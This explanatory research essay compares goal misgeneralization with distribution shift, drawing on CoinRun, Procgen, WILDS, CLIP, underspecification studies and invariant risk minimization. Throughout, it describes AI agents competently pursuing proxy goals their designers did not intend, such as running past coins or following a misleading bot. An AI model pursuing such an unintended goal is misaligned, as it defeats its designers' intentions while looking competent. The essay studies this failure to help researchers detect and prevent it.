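# Goal Misgeneralization or Distribution Shift: What Each Framing Tells Researchers to Do

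## What do the two framings say about the same failure?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later. Many failures fit both terms, and the choice between them affects what researchers do next. Researchers who treat a failure as distribution shift will usually ask how far performance fell and what training would have prevented the drop. If they treat it as goal misgeneralization, they will ask what goal the system is now pursuing and how training came to favor it over the intended one.

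Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behavior line by line. They choose a measure of success and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a model in many small steps until the model scores well. Research on goal misgeneralization began in reinforcement learning, where the model acts in an environment, such as a video game, and the measure of success is reward, a number the environment returns. Training produces a policy, a rule that determines the system's action from what it observes. Deployment is the use of that policy after training, and experiments use a set of test conditions in its place.

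A policy generalizes if it also does well in situations it wasn't trained on. A distribution is the range of situations together with how often each one comes up, and a situation outside the training range is called "out of distribution". Two policies can earn the same reward in every training situation and still act differently in a new one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it finds more readily) and on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from.

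### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it from pixels. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot do well by memorizing a few of them. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, in the training levels, but the researchers moved it to a random spot that the agent could reach in the test levels.

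On the test levels, the agent could still find its way through, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. The reward was correct, since the agent had earned points only for coins. But in training, moving right also got the agent the coin. "Move right" was a proxy, something that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not later.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, which makes it harder to say how complete the failure was. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and found that their agent missed it less often. The coin may therefore have slightly influenced the agent's behavior. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

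The agent might also have learned to head for the wall rather than to move right, because the coin always lay beside a wall in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this with levels whose end wall the agent could walk through. The agent reached that wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. Their training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates peaked when the agent stood just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. So two parts of the same system tracked different proxies after a single training run on a correct reward.

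The same game can also produce a more ordinary failure, in which the agent's skills do not carry over. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues show this happening to an agent after they corrupted its view of the game by changing the contrast. In their paper, they count an agent that dies or gets stuck as a failure of capability. Such an agent collects few coins, but so does the one that runs past them, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from a test score alone.

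### Competence and goals can fail separately

Vladimir Mikulik proposed a way to distinguish them in the essay *2-D Robustness* (2019). Generalization is usually described along one dimension, how well a system keeps its training performance in new conditions, but Mikulik used two. Capability robustness is the degree to which a system stays competent as conditions change, and goal robustness is the degree to which it keeps pursuing the same goal. A system can be high on one and low on the other. The coin-skipping agent has fairly high capability robustness and very low goal robustness. The agent with the corrupted view has low capability robustness, and its goal robustness is hard to judge because incompetent behavior gives little evidence of what goal a system is pursuing.

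Mikulik also co-wrote a longer 2019 paper that made the same distinction, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It describes an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go reliably to the doors, or just as reliably to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about models that internally search for outcomes that score well on some internal objective. The two 2022 accounts of goal misgeneralization do not assume such a search, since an agent can skip coins competently without one.

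There are two arguments for the second dimension. The first is that competence can make a failure worse. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. In training, it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward as it came in. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

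The other argument is that a remedy for one problem can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a system that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that estimates how good each outcome would be. Better predictions should reduce incompetent mistakes. But if the estimates of what is good are systematically wrong, better predictions also make the system more effective at bringing about the wrong outcomes. A researcher who tracks only an overall score might not anticipate this.

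Capability failures and goal failures are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that outside the laboratory, a wrong goal will often come with a loss of capability, which makes it hard for observers to tell the two apart. The review adds that developers are unlikely to deploy a system that fails so visibly, and it rates the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralization as weak, in contrast to distribution shift, which is very widely documented. Langosco and colleagues partly agree. They think capability and goal are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples, and they chose reinforcement learning partly because it offers a formal way to separate them. In that setting, capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to understanding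 what earns reward.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues first called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure" and took the present name from Shah's group. Their informal definition has three parts: the agent earns low reward in a changed environment, it continues to act capably, and it appears to optimize some reward other than the one it was trained on. The formal version has to give "appears to optimize" a meaning, and does so by comparing two explanations of the agent's behavior. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent did and where it ended up. One explanation treats the system as an agent with some reward function $R$, and the other as a mere device $d$ that follows a fixed rule:

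$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The $\eta$ terms are prior weights for how plausible each reward function or device was before anyone saw the behavior. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average over its test trajectories, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In other words, the policy fails, and pursuit of a goal explains the failure better than a fixed rule does.

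The researchers checked this on a small grid where an agent walks to a goal square. When they moved the goal, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that still walked to the old location was an agent. A policy that had memorized one route, and acted randomly once its starting point changed, scored about 0.07. A policy that found the goal wherever it was also scored 0.9999, which is why the definition needs low reward as a separate condition. The method does not extend far beyond toy cases, because good priors over goals are hard to choose and the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, the researchers proposed a plausible goal and tested it against a rival, as they did with the passable wall.

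Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system, with or without reward. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if a small amount of tuning, by prompting or brief further training, would get it to do the task well there. They call its behavior consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want to reach it, so it can be applied without settling the ongoing dispute over whether models have goals.

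One of their examples involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When it was next given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was, and answered 8 after the user told it. The ten examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask something before answering" equally well.

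The two definitions can classify the same behavior differently. Suppose the coin sits on a ledge that requires a jump the agent never learned and could not learn with a little tuning, and the agent runs purposefully past it to the end of the level. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization, since the agent acts toward a goal and earns little reward. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the agent could not have done what its designers wanted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more recent formal definition that also requires competence. The agent must be robustly capable in the new conditions with respect to some other objective, while its policies do very badly on its training objective.

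The 2022 definition for reinforcement learning doesn't specify how low a "low" reward must be. This matters most to readers concerned about catastrophe, because a score below the best possible one can still be a benefit. An agent that skips coins could satisfy either 2022 definition and harm nobody. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose comparing what happens when a system is deployed with what would have happened without it, then asking how much of the existing good the system undoes. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot, but is far from catastrophic.

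Whether a behavior counts as goal misgeneralization also depends on what the designers intended. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of episodes, excluding those where the red line stood in the way. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines but correct generalization if they wanted yellow things, and neither the training data nor the behavior settles which description is right.

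### Both descriptions can be true

Researchers treat goal misgeneralization as a kind of failure under distribution shift rather than a rival explanation. Langosco and colleagues introduce it as a type of out-of-distribution failure, Shah and colleagues call it a strict subset of generalization failures, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, covers it in a chapter on learning under distribution shift. A failure known under one framing can also be redescribed in the other. Shah and colleagues take a well-known failure in medical imaging, in which a model was more likely to diagnose pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients, and redescribe it as a system whose goal had become detecting the hospital. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to pick a software tool because of superficial cues in the prompt, whether or not the task needed the tool. It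 calls this "shortcut learning", the usual name for reliance on features that merely happen to predict the right answer, but the cues are also a proxy for whether the tool is needed.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, combine both descriptions in one definition. They sort a game's levels by whether pursuing a proxy goal can conflict with pursuing the intended one. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so training there can never discourage the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount. A "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift" is a change from training, where a share $\alpha$ of levels are distinguishing, to deployment, where a larger share $\beta$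 are. The shift is dangerous when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one. In the original CoinRun training, $\alpha$ was zero.

In that definition, the shift explains why a policy with a perfect training record could fail, and the pair of goals identifies which change mattered. Levels also differ in their layout and enemies, but only the position of the coin separates "get the coin" from "move right". CoinRun's training levels were already varied by the standards of the field, because its makers generate them by program so that agents will learn general skills. Agents trained on these levels learned to get through unfamiliar ones, but they didn't learn to pursue the coin until researchers varied its position too.

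The goal description is also incomplete, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. It establishes that training could yield either the intended goal or the proxy, but it does not predict which. To predict that, researchers have to know something about the model's inductive biases, which is a question about generalization in the ordinary sense.

### What researchers measure and change

The framings therefore differ mostly over which experiment to run next. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, measures performance under distribution shift. It tested a set of policies under normal conditions, where success rates were between 63.8 and 98.5 percent, and again after altering the conditions before the start of the task, where average success fell to between 33.9 and 71.2 percent. Those figures show how much the changes reduced performance, but not whether a robot fumbled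 the task or competently carried out a different one.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured agents' preferences instead of their success rates. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes in mazes, then put each agent in 276 new environments containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used part of each agent's choices to give every object a score, and the scores predicted which object the agent would favor in about 90 percent of the held-out pairs. So the agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes had a consistent structure, which a count of failures would not have shown.

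The two framings also emphasize different remedies. Researchers working on distribution shift often try to improve data coverage, meaning how much of the range of later situations the training data includes. They also use invariance methods, which favor features whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every training environment. Researchers working on goal misgeneralization use decorrelated training, which means finding cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal and adding them to training so that following the proxy loses reward. Some use goal-level interpretability, the study of a model's internals to find what it pursues and to predict or change its behavior from that. Others aim for deference, in which a system asks for guidance or leaves a decision to a supervisor instead of acting on its own guess.

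| | Distribution shift | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| **What researchers measure** | The drop in score between training conditions and changed ones | Which goal the behavior fits in distinguishing cases, and whether the system is still competent there |
| **What they change** | Data coverage; the training method, for example with an invariance method | The link between proxy and reward, through decorrelated training; the model's internals; when the system defers |
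| **What counts as success** | A score that stays high when conditions change | Pursuit of the intended goal where the proxy points elsewhere, or a request for guidance |
| **In CoinRun** | Coins collected on altered levels | Whether the agent heads for the coin or for the end of the level when the two lie apart |

The columns overlap considerably. Decorrelated training is a targeted kind of data coverage, and Shah and colleagues list more diverse training data first among their remedies. Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariance methods might help a model learn the true cause of its reward. But the two standards of success can lead to different judgments of the same agent. If further training teaches a CoinRun agent to cope with altered contrast, it survives more levels and scores higher wherever the coin is at the end. That is progress by the left-hand column's standard, but the agent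 still runs past a misplaced coin. An agent that stopped at the first misplaced coin and asked what to do would collect fewer coins on its own, but it would have done well by the right-hand column's standard.

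## Do robustness benchmarks and broader data address the failure?

Researchers who study distribution shift usually measure it with a benchmark, a shared dataset and scoring rule that lets groups compare their models. Benchmarks and broader data coverage can both help with goal misgeneralization, but only if the data include distinguishing cases. Many benchmarks seem to contain few of these, and an average score can hide how a model does on them.

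### How WILDS measures a shift

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets whose shifts arise in real use, not from artificial changes such as recoloring images. The tasks include finding tumors in tissue slides, identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and flagging toxic online comments. Each example has a domain, the group it came from, such as a particular hospital or camera. Koh and colleagues describe the training and test data as two mixtures of domains:

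$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}}\,P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}}\,P_d$$

Here $P_d$ is the distribution of examples in domain $d$, and $q_d$ is that domain's share of the data. A shift is a change in these shares. In the tumor dataset, the test hospital's training share is zero because none of the training slides come from it. In the dataset of online comments, every group in the test also appears in training, but some are rare, and the benchmark scores a model on the group where it does worst.

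The drop in accuracy caused by a distribution shift is hard to measure because the new data may also be harder for any model. Suppose a model that detects heads of wheat does worse on fields in a new region. The shift might be responsible, or the wheat there might grow more densely, which makes the heads harder to pick out. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the test regions, and compared the two models on the same test images. The second model scored 63.3 percent and the first 49.6, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the gap of nearly 14 points, which comes from the first model's unfamiliarity with the regions. This comparison needs labeled data from the test domains, and the researchers did not always have enough. For tumors, they instead compared accuracy on the training hospitals, 93.2 percent, with accuracy on the new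 one, 70.3 percent.

Koh and colleagues selected ten datasets on which scores fell, so their results do not show how often real shifts do harm. They left out several shifts where the drop was modest, including some between product categories and time periods in online reviews. They also tried three training methods meant to cope with shifts, but these mostly did no better than standard training.

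A drop in performance on a new hospital's slides is as ambiguous as a low score in CoinRun. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so the model might be worse at recognizing tumors under an unfamiliar stain. It might also have learned to use some feature of the training hospitals' slides as a proxy for tumors.

### More levels, but the same place for the coin

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, studied how variety in training affects generalization. Their benchmark, Procgen, has 16 games, including CoinRun, with procedurally generated levels. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on unseen levels.

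In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels, which is unusual because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the variety of levels acts as a curriculum, in which an agent can use what it learns on some levels to get through others.

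They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where an agent reached the next level only by completing the current one. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An agent's score on familiar levels was therefore a poor guide to its skill. Training on more varied levels largely solved that problem.

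But varied levels help only with what the program varies, and CoinRun's program always puts the coin at the end of the level. No level in a set of 100 or 100,000 can distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that only runs to the end, so the number of levels is a poor measure of data coverage. The test levels come from the same program, so an agent that only runs to the end could score as well on them as on the training levels. Procgen's standard test can therefore show whether an agent has memorized its training levels, but not whether it is pursuing the coin.

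One of the benchmark's own baselines shows how predictable the coin's position is. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with the screen blanked out to find out what score was trivially achievable in each game. In CoinRun, such an agent scored about 5 out of 10. Since the coin is the only source of reward, the agent must have reached it in about half of its levels without seeing anything.

### What varied data did for image models

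The best evidence for broader data comes from models that learn from images and text together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with captions. Standard ImageNet models learn from about 1.2 million labeled photographs. On shifted versions of the ImageNet test, CLIP was 6 to 74 points more accurate than standard models in the comparisons that Fang and colleagues show in their conference slides. They call this an improvement in "effective robustness", which means accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on ordinary data would predict.

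CLIP had far more training data than the standard models, and the data came from a different source. It also learned from captions instead of category labels, and its training objective rewarded it for matching each image to its own caption. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They concluded that the main cause was its more varied training data, not its use of language or its training objective.

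This matters for goal misgeneralization because varied data can break the link between a proxy and the right answer without anyone identifying the proxy. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a classifier trained on cows in pasture and camels on sand. The classifier may learn that any animal on grass is a cow. A dataset of hundreds of millions of images probably includes some cows on beaches and camels on grass, even if nobody looked for them. Such images could be part of why CLIP is robust, but Fang and colleagues did not test this.

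Later work has qualified the case for broader data. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared six public sources of images and captions as training data for CLIP. How well each source worked depended heavily on the shift, and no source was best across all shifts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2025) found that when data are noisy and contain enough irrelevant features, models that do better on ordinary data can do worse on shifted data. Larger datasets did not fix this and may sometimes have made it worse.

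Training on data from across the web has also made progress harder to interpret. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, note that benchmark scores rose dramatically once researchers started from models trained on web-scale data. The rise might reflect better methods for handling shifts, or only stronger starting models. A model trained on much of the web may also have already seen images like those in the test. A high score would then show that the training data covered the test conditions, and would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in conditions the data did not cover.

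### Equal scores can hide different models

Broader data is harder to rely on because models with the same training and the same test score often behave differently outside the training distribution, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution.

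They distinguish underspecification from a direct conflict between the training data and the task. An example of such a conflict is a medical dataset in which doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged to be cancerous. If the marks carry information that the rest of the image lacks, the highest-scoring model has to use them, and any well-trained model will share the flaw. When training is underspecified, a model without the flaw could score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. CoinRun's original training was underspecified because running to the end of the level earned as much reward as seeking the coin.

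D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of roughly $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ themselves. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, but about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 15 percent in the second. In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found pairs that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitting procedure returned different pairs depending on its starting values.

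They found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the altered ones, so choosing the model with the best ordinary score would not reliably have selected a robust one.

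Differences in accuracy on pixelated images could be differences in skill alone. Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues comes closer to goal misgeneralization, because it measured which cue a model used. They trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent on the ordinary test. They then used sentences where a pronoun might refer to someone named by profession, but the wording was enough to settle the answer. They measured how closely each version's tendency to link professions with gender followed actual employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had little relation to the ordinary test score, so that score did not reveal that some versions relied much more than others on gender as a proxy.

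More data and a larger model improved average accuracy but did not determine which solution training would find. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model that was first trained on about 300 million images. Its accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5 percent, compared with 19.7 percent for the smaller model. But its training runs still differed from one another, and on images with altered contrast they differed more than the smaller model's did, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8.

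Koh and colleagues did not find the same pattern in WILDS. Across its datasets, excluding two that they score on small groups, the standard deviation between repeated runs averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on ordinary data. They suggest this may be because WILDS provides training data from several domains and a separate set of shifted examples for choosing between models. If they are right, some variety in the data used for training and selection can narrow the range of solutions, though models with similar scores may still use different features.

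### Average scores and worst groups

An average score can favor an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose that 99 percent of CoinRun's test levels keep the coin at the end and 1 percent put it somewhere else. A skilled agent that always goes to the end, and never touches a coin that has moved, gets the coin in 99 percent of levels. A clumsier agent that looks for the coin reaches it 95 percent of the time, wherever it is.

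| | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skilled agent that runs to the end** | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| **Clumsier agent that seeks the coin** | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Anyone choosing by the average would pick the agent that ignores the coin. If the coin then moved in every level, that agent's score would drop to 0 percent while the other's stayed at 95. The coin-seeking agent would have the higher average only if more than 5 percent of the test levels had a moved coin. A benchmark that includes some distinguishing cases, but too few, can therefore still reward the proxy.

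The usual reply is that benchmarks can report results for the worst group instead of the average. This reverses the ranking in the example, and WILDS already does it for several datasets. The gap between average and worst-group performance is largest in the dataset of online comments, where earlier research had found that classifiers could learn to associate the mere mention of some groups with toxicity. Koh and colleagues scored toxic and non-toxic comments separately for each of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. A model produced by standard training had an average accuracy of 92.2 percent but only 56.0 percent on the worst group.

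But evaluators need some idea of what the proxy might be to define useful groups. The comments benchmark works because researchers already suspected that models were using mentions of identity. In CoinRun, an evaluator could divide the levels by length or number of enemies, and an agent that runs to the end would still get a perfect score in every group. Dividing them by the coin's position means asking what the agent might be pursuing instead of the coin, which is the first question researchers ask under the goal misgeneralization framing.

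Each test example also needs a label for its group. Stanford HAI describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Researchers can measure how often this happens only if someone has recorded which X-rays show a tube.

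Each group must also contain enough examples. In the CoinRun example, a test of 100 levels has about a 37 percent chance of including no moved coin. A test of 1,000 levels would include about ten, enough to distinguish an agent that scores 0 percent from one that scores 95, but not to rank two agents that score 80 and 90. Dividing the data by several properties at once leaves fewer examples in each group, since ten yes-or-no properties produce 1,024 groups.

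Researchers can sometimes use groups that are already in the data. For product reviews, WILDS treats each reviewer as a group and reports accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which was 53.8 percent when average accuracy was 71.9 percent. This method doesn't require a theory of what the model is doing wrong, but it exposes a proxy only if the proxy fails for some reviewers more than others.

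A low score for one group isn't proof that a model learned a proxy either. Koh and colleagues used records of police stops in New York to test models that predict whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed greatly by race and location, but training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences. The researchers concluded that the records for those groups were probably noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

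### Do common benchmarks test for proxies at all?

Worst-group scores are useful only if the test contains a group for which the proxy fails. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) examined leading benchmarks for shifted data and concluded that most do not appear to test for harmful spurious correlations, which are proxies like the grass behind the cows.

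Salaudeen and colleagues start from a common pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Models that are more accurate on ordinary data are usually also more accurate on shifted data, so plotting the two accuracies for many models gives points close to a rising line. A harmful spurious correlation should disturb this pattern, because relying on it raises accuracy on ordinary data and lowers it on shifted data. They worked out the conditions under which a shift exposes such reliance and showed that the line disappears under those conditions, but most of the datasets they examined still had the line.

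The pattern could also mean, more reassuringly, that the benchmarks are sound and spurious correlations do little harm in practice. Many researchers had taken the line as evidence for this. The audit alone cannot rule it out, since the line would rise whether harmful correlations were missing only from the benchmarks or from the real world too. But Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) had already found several real datasets on which ordinary and shifted accuracy moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the harm is not confined to theory.

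Later in 2025, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues provided stronger evidence in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They looked for failures that benchmark averages might conceal. For each dataset, they trained between about 700 and 4,200 models and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They then used an optimization procedure to search for a subset of those examples on which models with higher accuracy on unshifted data did worse. To check whether the pattern held beyond the models used in the search, they measured it again on held-out models.

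On a chest X-ray benchmark, the correlation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data was 0.86 across the whole test set, but −0.60 within a subset of 55,000 of its roughly 71,000 images. On a wildlife benchmark, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 within a subset of 1,000 images, about a sixth of the total. The images in this subset tended to show animals partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the remaining images looked more like the training data, with the animal centered and in daylight. Such subsets varied widely in size, and on a benchmark of drawings and photographs the largest was only 6 percent of the shifted data.

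The researchers point out that a large subset with a negative correlation need not exist, even if a procedure searches for one. For comparison, they tested random subsets, which kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong, which had a correlation near zero. The procedure was therefore not just collecting hard or mislabeled images. These results make it difficult to treat a positive correlation as evidence that proxies are harmless, though they don't show how often the selected examples would come up in deployment.

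This approach also removes part of the difficulty with worst-group scores, because nobody has to name the groups first. But it requires training many models. The tumor benchmark needed at least 610 before the correlation stabilized, which would be impractical for the largest AI systems. The approach also finds the examples on which models fail without identifying the proxy behind the failure. In the X-ray subset, 68 percent of images had a label for certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61 percent of the full test set. That difference gives researchers a lead, but they would need further experiments to find out what the models were using instead of signs of disease.

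## Can invariance methods pick out the intended feature?

Researchers can often find examples on which a model fails without finding out which proxy is responsible. They designed invariance methods to remove such a proxy without identifying it, by favoring features that are equally reliable in every training environment. This can work if the proxy is more reliable in some training environments than in others. It can't work in the original CoinRun training, where the coin is at the end of every level, because running to the end is exactly as reliable as seeking the coin.

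### One classifier for every environment

Suppose that 80 percent of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90 percent of those photographed in another. Researchers usually pool and shuffle such photographs before training, which hides that pasture is a stronger clue in one country than in the other. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the two sets apart. A model should then discard the link between cows and pasture, because it varies between the countries, and rely on a cow's shape, which identifies it equally well in both.

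They illustrate the idea with a problem in which a model has to predict a number $Y$ from two others. One of these, $X_1$, is a cause of $Y$, and the other, $X_2$, is an effect of it:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1)$$

Here $N(0,s)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $s$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A predictor that uses both inputs does best with a weight of $1/(s+1)$ on $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$, so the best weight on $X_2$ is about 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. A predictor that uses only $X_1$ does best with a weight of 1 in both. It is less accurate in training, but it keeps working if the link between $Y$ and $X_2$ breaks. For example, if a later environment sets $X_2$ to a million, a predictor that puts weight on $X_2$ will make very large errors.

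Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for the stable predictor. It divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. Training then has to solve this problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

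Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, $R^e$ is the average loss (a measure of error) in environment $e$, and $w\circ\Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$. Ordinary training minimizes the sum on the left. The constraint on the right requires $w$ to do at least as well in every training environment as any other classifier $\bar w$ that uses the same features. A representation that passes on both $X_1$ and $X_2$ violates this constraint because the best weights for them differ between environments.

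The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimization problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2 \right]$$

In this version $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies its output. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how quickly the loss in an environment would change if $w$ moved away from 1. If scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient for that environment isn't zero and the objective adds a penalty. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

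A little algebra shows how the penalty singles out $X_1$. Let the predictor be $aX_1 + bX_2$ and let the loss be the squared error. The penalty in an environment with noise $s$ is zero exactly when

$$s\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2=0$$

For this to hold at two different values of $s$, both $b^2$ and the expression in parentheses must be zero. That leaves $b=0$ with $a$ equal to 0 or 1. A predictor with $a=0$ always outputs zero and has a higher loss, so the method selects $X_1$. But if $s$ were the same in both environments, there would be only one equation, and a curve of predictors would satisfy it. The predictor that ordinary training finds, which relies mostly on $X_2$, is on that curve, so the penalty would not reject it.

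### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, which they made from a standard set of handwritten digit images. They labeled digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Even a classifier that recognized every digit would therefore match only 75 percent of the final labels. They also colored each digit red or green. Color agreed with the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent of test images.

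In training, then, color predicted the label better than the digit did. A model that used only color would score about 85 percent on the training environments combined and 10 percent on the test. The researchers trained one network in the ordinary way and one with IRM. For comparison, they trained a third on grayscale copies of the images, so it could not use color.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
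|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| **IRM** | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| **Ordinary training on grayscale images** | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| **Best possible without color** | 75% | 75% |

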